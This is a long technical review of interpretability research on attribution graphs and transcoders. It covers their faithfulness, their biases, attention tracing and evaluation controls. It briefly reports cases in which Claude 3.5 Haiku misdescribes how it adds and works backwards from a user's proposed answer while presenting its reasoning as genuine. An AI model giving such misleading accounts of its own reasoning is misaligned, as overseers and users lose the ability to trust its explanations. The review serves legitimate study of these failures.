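For the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads respond to "correct answer" features on the key side. They always favour correct answers, and do so more strongly when the context calls for choosing an option. To check this, the researchers suppressed these features on option B and added them to A or C, and they report that the results confirmed the mechanism. It is still partly unclear how the model works out that 1945 is correct, because error nodes obscure the inputs from the question.

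Kamath and colleagues also used the method to study how Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Features on "banana" contributed to the answer in both cases, and the main difference was in which heads carried the information. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another when it clashes. Swapping a "yellow" feature for a "red" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected Haiku to recall the right colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. An ordinary attribution graph would hide the difference between the heads because it combines them all into one edge. The result agrees with recent work on open models, which had identified "consistency heads" by a different method.

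### Sparse attention units

Kamath and colleagues kept the model's own attention heads, while the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University in Shanghai replaces them. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. They suspect that heads, like neurons, may each do several unrelated jobs, and that several heads may share one job.

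Their solution, Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), is to attention what a transcoder is to an MLP layer. It learns to reproduce an attention layer's output with many simple units, of which only a few are active on any token. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, about 6,000 units replace the 12 heads of each layer, and 64 are active at a time. Each unit computes a single number at position q:

z_q = Σ_k A_qk (w · x_k)

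Each unit reads one direction w from earlier positions and writes one direction in proportion to z_q. It therefore has a single attention pattern to explain, even if its function was originally spread over several heads. He et al. found that about a quarter of their units were spread in this way.

One unit in Pythia performs induction for the word "you". When "thank" appears again after an earlier "thank you", the unit attends to the earlier "you" and makes "you" more likely as the next token. On the query side, its attention depends mainly on features for the current token, such as "thank", and on the key side it depends on features for "you" and the token before it. This is the standard induction mechanism, described in terms of features. In the original model, heads 5.0 and 5.7 carry it out in almost equal parts. The same study also found units that act as name movers.

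According to its software library, *Llamascopium*, OpenMOSS introduced complete replacement models, which combine transcoders with Lorsa units, in February 2026. In April, Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, began generating graphs from these models for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Attention units appear in the graphs as separate nodes (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). For each one, the site lists the single features and the pairs of query and key features that contribute most to its attention.

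Their example is the Dallas question, now with attention nodes in the graph. They report no interventions or accuracy figures for it, so it shows what the tool produces but does not yet establish how Qwen gets from Dallas to Austin. Reconstruction error is a particular concern because Kamath and colleagues had also tried replacing attention layers and rejected the approach after errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

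### Dallas and the two names without a replacement model

A third approach avoids trained replacements altogether. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, use the original model's weights to explain why a head attends from one token to another. Singular value decomposition splits the head's QK matrix into pairs of directions:

W_QK = Σ_m σ_m u_m v_mᵀ

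A query along u_m increases attention to a key along v_m, with strength σ_m. ACC++ calculates how much each earlier head or MLP layer wrote along each direction, then removes the largest contributions one at a time until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed contributions count as the cause, and the search continues from there towards the input. Because ACC++ measures the weight after softmax, it accounts for competition between tokens.

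On the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2 2B, ACC++ found that head 18.5 moves "Austin" from the "Dallas" position to the end. MLP layer 17 makes the head attend to "Dallas" by writing a signal for geographic associations at the last token. Franco and colleagues describe no separate Texas step, but ACC++ does not trace what causes an MLP layer's output, so it could easily miss one. The *circuit-tracer* graph of the same model complements this analysis, because it had "Texas" features on "Dallas" but did not explain where the heads attended.

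The same study reran indirect-object identification on GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. Wang and colleagues had described a single circuit for sentences with the two names in either order. ACC++ found two clearly different groups of circuits, depending on the order. The name mover 9.9 belongs to both groups but receives different signals in each.

In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item of a pair. Head 8.6, one of the S-inhibition heads in the 2022 account, writes the same signal at the final "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the signals match. This may be a version of the position signal that Wang and colleagues measured but did not fully explain. When the correct name comes first, this signal would point to the wrong person, and the model relies on more general cues about parallel structure.

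A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. In GPT-2 small, 63 per cent of the descriptions they tested fitted the signal's strongest examples better than random text, by a statistical test. The traces are also longer than the old list of 26 heads, with 85 nodes and 154 edges on average. (A node is a component at one token position, so a head can appear more than once.)

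ACC++ does not use features, so this is not a rerun of IOI with an attention-aware attribution graph. Other studies come closer:

- Kamath and colleagues mention earlier work that calculated QK attributions for some IOI heads alongside transcoder graphs. It took the list of important heads from Wang and colleagues, so it could not test whether the new method would have found them.
- *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) traced parts of the circuit in GPT-2 and identified signals that its heads use to communicate.
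- Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, computed CLT graphs for GPT-2 on several tasks, including IOI and greater-than. They compared the normal model with a version they had retrained to use only 0.22 per cent of its attention connections.

In the retrained model, accounting for 90 per cent of an average edge took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of token positions. But Draye and colleagues pooled these figures over ten graphs from different tasks, and the one graph they explain in detail is about opposites. None of these studies builds an IOI graph from scratch, explains its attention with pairs of features, and checks the graph against the 26 heads.

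## How closely the replacement model matches the original

An attribution graph is only as reliable as the replacement model behind it, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares to a model organism in biology, an animal that researchers study in place of the one they want to understand. There are three separate questions about how good a stand-in it is:

- Does it give the same output as the original?
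- How much of the computation do its features account for?
- Does it reach the output by the same steps?

Good results on one question do not guarantee good results on the others.

### The same output

Ameisen and colleagues ran the replacement model without the error terms that make a local replacement model exact. With their largest CLT for the 18-layer research model, which had 10 million features, the replacement model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50 per cent of prompts.

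The researchers took prompts from a public collection of text and kept only those on which the original model was right but gave its answer a probability below 80 per cent. This removed tokens that are very easy to predict, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. The agreement figure is for the research model, not Claude 3.5 Haiku. Agreement also depends heavily on the model and the prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 per cent agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on its own prompts.

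Reconstruction error measures the mismatch inside the network, and the CLT is trained to minimise it. The error, scaled to make models roughly comparable, was about 11.5 per cent for the research model, with an average of 88 active features per token. Haiku's larger CLT had almost twice the error, at 21.7 per cent, with an average of 235 active features per token.

These averages can hide large differences between layers. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. When they allowed every layer the same number of active features, the error was below 4 per cent in the last layer and above 40 per cent in layers 15 to 19. Ameisen and colleagues found abstract features mostly in the middle layers of their models. If Haiku resembles Qwen, its average understates the error in the middle layers, where intermediate steps are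 most likely to be.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* describes a replacement for Gemma 3 4B that keeps only the most active neurons and adds a trained linear correction. This replacement matched the original model's output probabilities more closely than a transcoder replacement did, even though it reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately. Some of what transcoders reproduce therefore seems to have little effect on what the model writes.

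### How much of the graph the features explain

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Both range from 0 to 1 and use the same influence values that determine which nodes are pruned.

- **The completeness score** is an average over nodes. For each node, researchers calculate the share of its input that comes from features and tokens instead of error nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more in the average.
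- **The replacement score** is the share of all influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens instead of at error nodes.

In the invented strawberry graph, the token has an influence of 0.8 and the error node 0.2, so the replacement score is 0.8. The share of input that does not come from errors is 0.9 for the "red" logit, 0.875 for "say red" and 1 for "dessert". If the logit has a weight of 1 and each feature is weighted by its influence (0.8 for "say red" and 0.1 for "dessert"), the completeness score is (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.1) / 1.9 = 0.89.

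The replacement score is stricter than the completeness score because errors accumulate along a path. If errors make up a tenth of every node's input, the completeness score is 0.9 for a path of any length, but the replacement score for a five-step path is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

| Model | Transcoders | Prompts | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | CLT | One | 0.80 | 0.61 |
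| 18-layer research model | PLTs | The same one | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Four kinds of CLT | Average of 100 | 0.89–0.90 | 0.58–0.62 |

The prompt for the research model was "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone". Its CLT and PLT graphs have similar completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78) but very different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37). Path length could explain most of this difference. On another prompt, the average path from the tokens to the output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. Raising each completeness score to the power of that length gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, close to the measured replacement scores. The close fit is partly luck, since the lengths come from a different prompt, but it suggests that the CLT does better here because its paths are shorter rather than because it explains each step much better.

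Other groups also found higher replacement scores for CLTs than for PLTs. Lindsey and colleagues report this in their joint review for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, even with the same number of parameters, though PLTs were "not dramatically worse". They also fine-tuned one set of transcoders for GPT-2 to bring the replacement's output probabilities closer to the original's. This shrank the gap by more than a third, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705, meaning the features explained slightly less of the graph.

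The scores also depend on choices that have little to do with understanding:

- **The number of active features.** Of the four CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues compared, the one with the worst reconstruction had the second-best replacement score. They attribute this to its 452 active features per token, compared with at most 360 for the others.
- **The length of the text.** In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), both scores rose as conversations got longer, for reasons that remain unclear.
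- **Pruning.** If pruned nodes count as errors, a graph for an acronym had a completeness score of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. The graph that a person reads is therefore less complete than the unpruned scores suggest.

### Whether the steps are the same

Both scores describe the replacement model's own graph, so neither can show that the original model works the same way. Interventions in the original model provide better evidence.

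Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one feature at a time, and measured how later features responded. They compared these effects with each feature's influence on the others in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the pairs of features were in the same order on both measures. Few pairs had a large influence but no measurable effect, or the reverse.

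The agreement between the replacement model and the original is encouraging, but the method guaranteed some of it. The comparison used constrained patching over three layers, which guarantees the direct effects on features that read from those layers. It also ignored whether an effect was positive or negative, so a graph could score well even with excitation and inhibition swapped.

In a second test, the researchers made the same change in the 18-layer model and in its local replacement model, then compared the effects on the whole internal state at each layer. One layer after the change, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length at that angle would have an error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the effects at that layer differed mainly in direction.

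The errors compounded over later layers. The direction of the effect drifted gradually, but its size could become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation causes the errors in size. PLTs matched the original's direction about as well and had a smaller squared error one layer later, but the errors of the largest PLTs then grew slightly faster.

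The graph therefore predicts the effects of a change reasonably well a few layers later, but poorly many layers later. This matters less for results such as the swap of Texas for California, because the researchers used the replacement model only to choose which features to change and read the new answer from the original model.

Researchers can also compare the steps through a layer's Jacobian, the matrix of how fast each output changes with each input. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that the Jacobian captures much of a single layer's mechanism. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that in Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobians of a per-layer transcoder and the MLP layer it replaces have a similarity of about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that closely copy single neurons, and the other features alone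 reached about 0.05. It is hard to say how bad 0.3 is, because Olah expects superposition to blur the MLP layer's own Jacobian, so even a good transcoder should not match it perfectly.

### Shorter paths and lost steps

The path lengths of 2.3 and 3.7 come from the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", on which the CLT merged a chain of Copenhagen features. Merging makes the graph tidier and also helps researchers trace paths. If the PLTs lack a feature for one link in such a chain, a researcher cannot trace the path back any further.

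But the CLT graph also lost the interactions between Copenhagen and Denmark features. A Denmark feature represents something the model has inferred, rather than repeating a Copenhagen feature, so the CLT may have removed a real step in the computation along with the repetition.

Nobody knows the true circuit for this prompt, so the example cannot settle whether the CLT is wrong. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, therefore built a small network and set its weights by hand. It computes

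(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The network has two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1 and the other is 0. If they are equal, both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron, which is active only when both pairs differ:

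i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

| a, b | c, d | e + f | g + h | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | −1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream. The network works in two steps, because i depends on e, f, g and h, and the network produces no answer without the second-layer neuron.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced the output of both layers perfectly using eight first-layer features and no second-layer features. Four of the eight each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four activated when one of the XORs was false and cancelled the corresponding values.

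A graph of this CLT would connect the inputs directly to the answer, as if the network had memorised a table. Per-layer transcoders also reproduced the outputs perfectly, but their second-layer features read only e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does. They could not skip the intermediate step because their first-layer features cannot write to the second layer's output.

#### Why the penalty favours the shortcut

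The CLT needs active first-layer features anyway to reproduce e, f, g and h. Lange and colleagues point out that giving such a feature another decoder vector adds very little to the sparsity penalty. The penalty depends on the length of all the feature's decoder vectors concatenated, and concatenating N vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length √N, not N.

The tanh function in the penalty further reduces the penalty for the extra vector. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature has one decoder vector of length 1 and that its activation times the constant c is 1. Its penalty is tanh(1) = 0.76. A second decoder vector of the same length raises this to tanh(1.41) = 0.89, an increase of 0.13. A separate feature in the second layer, with the same activation and one decoder vector of the same length, would add another 0.76. Writing the answer from the first layer therefore adds about a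 sixth as much penalty as using an intermediate step.

Shortcuts need more features as problems grow. With n pairs of inputs instead of two, a layered network of this kind needs 2n + 1 neurons, while a table of all the true cases needs 2ⁿ entries. For ten pairs, that is 21 neurons and 1,024 entries. But the penalty applies only to active features, and at most one table entry is active at a time, so the limit is the size of the dictionary. Haiku's CLT had 30 million features. The extra room for shortcuts may be related to the slight decline in faithfulness that Ameisen and colleagues saw in their larger dictionaries, although they did not test for skipped steps.

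### Signs of the bias in language models

If early features are an efficient way to produce later outputs, a CLT should use more features in its early layers than PLTs do. Lange and colleagues trained both kinds on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and the same 100 million tokens. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the PLTs had similar numbers across layers.

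Other CLTs follow this pattern less clearly. In the joint review, Lindsey and colleagues mention that the number of active features generally rose through the layers and dropped sharply only near the end. In the Qwen CLT of Zhuo and colleagues, the number peaked at 14.4 in layer 16 and fell to 0.9 in the last layer. Layer 3 still had 13.8 active features, far more than its low reconstruction error would suggest, and Zhuo and colleagues cite the low penalty on decoder vectors as the likely reason. The Qwen CLT probably has the bias too, but it also needs features in the middle layers, which are harder to reconstruct.

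Lange and colleagues also compared attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B on several dozen prompts. With a CLT, nearly all of the contribution to the top answer came from features in the first two layers, while with PLTs it was spread fairly evenly across layers. The two sets of transcoders came from different teams, so differences in training may explain part of the contrast.

#### The word "sell" in the MIT licence

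Their most detailed case is a passage from the MIT licence, a standard text included with much free software. Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The PLT graph has two important groups of late features at the word "or". One promotes forms of "sell", and the other promotes present-tense verbs in general.

The verb features are not specific to the licence. Lange and colleagues had a language model write 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active in the expected places on 11 of the prompts with lists and on none of the others. When the researchers suppressed the features, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell", and they got similar results with a licence they had made up.

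The CLT had no counterpart to these features. Its graph linked the "sell" features mainly to features in the first two layers, most of which respond to particular tokens or are active almost everywhere. A reader would conclude from the PLT graph that the model uses general grammar and corrects it with a little memorised text, but from the CLT graph that it has simply memorised the passage.

The suppression experiment favours the PLT graph, because it changed the original model's output as expected from the verb label. But PLTs can also be unfaithful. Olah trained a single-layer transcoder to imitate a network that computes absolute values. In 5 per cent of the training data, the input was the same vector, with its first three coordinates set to 1 and the rest to 0. The transcoder learned a feature for that exact vector, although the network processes it like any other input. The sparsity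 penalty favours memorising the vector because this takes one active feature instead of the three needed to represent the true mechanism.

The MIT licence also occurs many times in training data. The CLT could therefore show pure memorisation because of this fault as well as because it skips layers. Lange and colleagues concede that without knowing the true circuit, they cannot rule out that the CLT is right and the intermediate structure is an artefact of the PLTs.

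*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that in open cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, features that write more to later layers tend to be less similar to any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. The paper presents this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections are not faithful. That suspicion is reasonable, but a feature that correctly summarises the work of several layers would not resemble a single neuron either.

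### Objections to the toy model

One reader wanted to see an input on which the CLT fails. If the CLT uses a different mechanism from the hand-built network, it should give a different answer for some inputs outside its training data, such as values other than 1 and −1. With a = 3, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the hand-built network computes e = 3 and so i = 2, even though c and d are equal. There is no particular reason to expect a table learned from the 16 normal inputs to produce 2. Lange and colleagues had not run such a test but agreed that it would be interesting, perhaps in real language models too.

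The reader went further and argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. Lange and colleagues disagreed. Two programs might give the same answer for every input even though one multiplies by repeated addition and the other uses the method children learn at school. Which view is right depends on what the graph is for. A different mechanism with the same results is good enough for predicting how a model will behave, but not for finding out whether Haiku represents Texas before it answers "Austin".

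Another reader suggested that a faithful one-layer CLT might be possible for this problem, and that the licence case might only show that one CLT had missed one feature. Lange and colleagues replied that no one-layer account can be faithful to a two-step circuit, even if its output is accurate. They also said that they expected the penalty to make CLTs miss middle-layer features, and that they were working on more cases.

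A third reader had tried the remedy they considered most promising, adding up the lengths of the decoder vectors layer by layer so that the sparsity penalty for N vectors grows roughly as N instead of √N. In CLTs for Qwen 3, this made little difference to how the active features were spread across layers. If the √N scaling were the main cause of the bias, the change should have had a larger effect. The effect may have been small because the tanh still levels off, so extra vectors add little to the penalty for a feature that is already strongly active.

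### Reading a graph with this bias in mind

CLT training favours leaving out intermediate steps, so finding a step is stronger evidence than not finding one. The "Texas" features in Haiku's graph are therefore stronger evidence of an intermediate step than they would be from a method without this bias. They still need to be checked with the swap experiments, because a transcoder can also learn features that have no equivalent in the original model.

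The same bias may inflate the direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin", so the graph may overstate how much the model relies on a memorised association.

A graph with no intermediate step is weak evidence that the model has none. This affects the finding that Claude misdescribes how it adds, which rests partly on the graph for 36 + 59 having no carried 1. The interventions support the two routes in the graph, but they do not rule out a carry step that the CLT merged into its features for the sum.

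Comparing the CLT graph with a PLT graph of the same prompt can reveal a missing step, as it did for the licence. Lange and colleagues also propose a direct test in which researchers block what one layer passes to the next. The behaviour should survive if the layers only repeat the same concept, but break down if the later layer turns an intermediate result into something new. This was easy to test in the toy network, where every value had its own direction. In a language model, a researcher first has to find the direction of the suspected step, and a CLT that skipped the step cannot supply it.

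## What counts as proof: the GPT-2 studies and the Claude studies compared

Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that retains 87 per cent of the model's performance on indirect-object identification (IOI). The diagrams of the four Claude cases have no such score. The main evidence for them is that interventions changed the model's answer in the way the graph suggested.

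### A score for a task, a diagram for a prompt

The IOI circuit is a claim about which attention heads perform a task on any sentence of a certain kind. Wang and colleagues tested the circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. It failed the hardest version of the completeness test, which was useful because it showed that their list of heads was missing something.

The claim in each Claude case study is about a single prompt. Most earlier work had looked for circuits behind a whole task, which is partly why Ameisen and colleagues had to devise many of their own evaluations. They chose not to measure whether the simplified diagrams are sufficient to produce the behaviour. The diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting features, so even a correct diagram could fail such a test.

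The GPT-2 study suggests a way around this, because its knockouts used averages over similar sentences, which left the grammar intact. Anthropic could do the same for Dallas by setting every feature outside the diagram to its average over many prompts that ask for the capital of the state containing a given city. The routine features that all these prompts require would stay on. Ameisen and colleagues propose a similar approach for future work, comparing families of prompts and disregarding the features they share.

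A faithfulness score would not settle the matter, though. Ameisen and colleagues cite Miller and others, who found that these scores can change a great deal with seemingly insignificant details of how researchers remove components. The 87 per cent score for IOI applies to one method of removing them.

### Execution traces and algorithms

In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues call attribution graphs "execution traces" to contrast them with algorithms, which give the steps for any input. An attribution graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it computes x + y.

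One trace is compatible with many algorithms. The lookup feature for 6 + 9 could be one of a hundred separate entries or part of a single rule, and only tests on other sums can show which. The addition case comes closest to describing an algorithm because its operand plots and global weights cover all 10,000 sums.

Combining several traces is difficult because a feature can be active on every prompt but missing from some of the pruned graphs. In another of the Claude studies, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they labelled as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Keeping only the features common to all three graphs would therefore lose half of those that were active every time.

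Circuits for whole tasks have the opposite problem, because averaging over prompts can merge several mechanisms into one. When Franco and colleagues traced IOI prompts individually, they found two groups of circuits, depending on which name came first. Ameisen and colleagues want a circuit whose parts and connections hold for every input, but concede that their own graphs are only "locally valid".

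### Precautions in the Claude papers

The two Claude papers took several precautions that other researchers could copy:

- They fixed the labels and groups of features before measuring the results of interventions, so they could not rename a group to suit its effect.
- They ran the interventions in the original model.
- They showed the unexplained parts of the computation as error nodes, so a reader can see where a path breaks off.
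- They published interactive graphs in which readers can inspect the features behind each box.
- They presented the results as "existence proofs", meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts.
- They stated that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried.

One sound example is enough to prove that a mechanism exists, so the researchers could prove this even though they published only successes. But choosing the most satisfying graphs can also favour graphs that are convincing by accident. Suppose that out of 100 prompts, 20 give a clear and correct graph and 5 give a clear but misleading one. Of the 25 prompts that seem successful, one in five would be misleading.

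The remedy is to collect new evidence after choosing the case. Lindsey and colleagues say they tried to run validation experiments only after identifying a case as interesting. If they kept to this, they did not choose cases based on whether they passed the tests.

The quarter is a rough estimate of how often the method produced a satisfying graph. The researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, so the estimate does not predict how often the method would work on random text. It also isn't an accuracy rate, because it does not measure how many of the satisfying graphs were right. Lindsey and colleagues believe that even in the successful cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

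### Weak points in the interventions

Ameisen and colleagues usually changed a whole group of features at once and checked whether the effects went in the expected direction. A group of ten features could pass this test even if one of them produced the whole effect and the other nine were mislabeled. The features were also grouped by hand, and another researcher might have grouped them differently. The graphs make much finer predictions about how much changing any one feature should alter any other, and these experiments leave most of them untested.

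The researchers also typically tried the intervention at several layers and reported the layer with the largest effect, which tends to overstate the typical effect. Publishing the result for every layer would solve this, and they did so for the "Analytics" features in the acronym prompt. Based on the graph, they had expected that effect to level off before layer 13 and then shrink.

The most serious limitation is that Claude is closed. Jacopin points out that nobody outside Anthropic has checked the whole experiment on where Haiku plans its rhymes. Studies of open models can show that the result is not general, but they cannot show that it is wrong about Haiku, which may plan its rhymes even if Gemma improvises.

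Some predictions can be tested by anyone who can send prompts to the model, without access to its weights. In a case about misleading explanations, Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a calculation that required the cosine of 23423 and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The graph suggested that Haiku had worked backwards from the 4. If so, a different proposed answer should change Haiku's answer, and it consistently did. When the calculation required the square root of 64 instead, Haiku got the right answer whatever answer was proposed. The IOI study also included a test that needed only prompts, in which an extra sentence repeated the other name.

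### Judging a microscope by its discoveries

Lindsey and colleagues compare their method to a microscope, which is useful if it leads to discoveries. They consider their case studies a better test of the method than the systematic evaluations in the companion paper.

This is a reasonable way to judge whether a method is useful. A tool that sometimes reveals a real mechanism nobody had guessed is valuable even if it fails on three prompts out of four. But showing that a particular discovery is real takes evidence from outside the tool, which some of the cases now have. Arora and colleagues found the intermediate "Texas" step in Llama's neurons without a transcoder, and Anthropic used a different method to find signs of "rabbit" as a planned rhyme in Claude Opus 4.6.

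The graphs also contradicted one of the researchers' expectations, that Haiku would improvise its rhymes. Lindsey and colleagues say the case studies revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed. They call this a subjective judgement, because they did not register their predictions in advance or make a blinded comparison. They could have asked colleagues to write down, before anyone computed a graph, how they thought Haiku would solve each prompt.

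The defence applies only to what the method finds. Lindsey and colleagues accept that if their graphs showed no sign of dangerous reasoning, this would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe, because the method could easily have missed such reasoning.

### Many explanations for one network

Even if an explanation passes every test, other explanations may pass them too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call this a problem of identifiability. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data can determine a single value for it. Méloux and colleagues asked whether the usual criteria for circuits single out one explanation.

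To find out, they trained a network so small that they could list every candidate. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, and it computed XOR. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps. One is "a or b, but not both", and another is "a without b, or b without a". Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations in two ways:

1. They started from circuits. They ran every possible part of the network on its own and kept those that gave the right answer every time, which left 85 circuits. Then they looked for ways to read each neuron as a logical step such as AND or OR. The circuits had about 536 consistent readings each on average.
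2. They started from algorithms. They took two ways of computing XOR and searched for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. A match was perfect if changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect as changing the corresponding neurons. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

Most of these explanations contradict one another. The median number of explanations found from circuits rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate.

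It is unclear how far this applies to language models. A logic gate with two inputs has only four cases to get right, so many different explanations can fit. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates. A language model learns far more tasks, which might reduce the number further, but it is also far larger, which might increase it. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge the gap between their networks and language models, and argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

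Two earlier examples show signs of the problem. The 13-head circuit scored about as well as the full IOI circuit on faithfulness, and the two kinds of transcoder gave different results for the word "sell" in the MIT licence.

Whether it matters that several explanations work equally well depends on their purpose. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a model can accept more than one. The Claude explanations also describe the steps the model takes, such as Haiku going from Dallas to Texas to Austin, so a different account of those steps would compete with them.

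### Dead salmon and random controls

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many regions without correcting for those that would appear to respond by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), from the same group as the XOR study, argues that interpretability has similar problems. It cites work in which sparse autoencoders found seemingly interpretable features in transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. The paper distinguishes four kinds of error, and each has a counterpart in the Claude cases:

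- **The result might change with another sample.** The injections into 25 poems succeeded 70 per cent of the time. If that means 35 successes in 50 trials, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 56 to 81 per cent. The paper gives no interval.
- **No explanation of the chosen kind fits well.** Error nodes reveal some of this.
- **Several explanations fit equally well.** The Claude papers did not search for rival graphs systematically.
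- **The measurement does not match the claim.** An active "Texas" feature does not show that the model uses it. The interventions address this directly.

The recommended safeguard is to run the same analysis on a system that cannot contain the mechanism, such as the same network with random weights. Versions that need less computation randomise one block of the network or rotate its activations at random. If the real result beats all 20 random versions, the probability of that happening by luck is 1 in 21, or just under 5 per cent.

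Jacopin used such controls when testing rhymes in open models. Random features had their largest effects at the same token as the chosen rhyme feature, so only the size of the effect, not its location, was evidence about rhyming. In Gemma 2 2B, the chosen feature raised its word's probability to 0.48, while none of ten random features raised the probability of its own word above 0.000004. When Jacopin randomised Gemma's weights, the effect almost disappeared.

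The published interventions on Claude do not include a control using random features of the same strength. This matters least for the Dallas case. A general disturbance might stop the model from saying "Austin", but it would not make the model name the right capital for five different places. Replacing "6 + 9" with "9 + 9" in the journal citation is similarly specific.

Controls matter most for the refusal case, where Lindsey and colleagues set the "unknown name" features to −20 times their normal activation to stop Haiku apologising. An equally large change to unrelated features might also have disrupted the apology. Repeating the experiment with random features would test this.

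*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them. This exemption applies to the attribution graphs, which Lindsey and colleagues describe as hypotheses, but not to the conclusion that Haiku plans its rhymes.

### A public benchmark

Wang and colleagues proposed both the IOI circuit and the criteria for judging it, and Anthropic likewise evaluated its own method. *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), provides common tests. Its four tasks are IOI, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. It uses open models, including GPT-2 small and Gemma-2 2B. Some of the test data is private, and the private IOI data contains names that do not occur in the public data.

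One part of the benchmark tests how well a method finds circuits. It defines faithfulness as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Faithfulness is (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)), where N is the whole model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with every component disabled. The measure m is the difference between the logits of two answers. For example, if m is 4 for the model, 3 for the circuit and −1 with everything disabled, the faithfulness is 4/5, or 0.8.

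A researcher can often raise a circuit's faithfulness by making the circuit larger. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections to all of them, and plot a curve. They compute two scores from it because researchers had used the word "faithfulness" for two different goals. The first score is the area under the curve, which is larger for circuits that perform the task well. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which is smaller for circuits that behave like the model, including its mistakes. A circuit that left out GPT-2's negative name movers, which work against the right answer, might have a faithfulness of 1.2, which would improve the first score and worsen the second.

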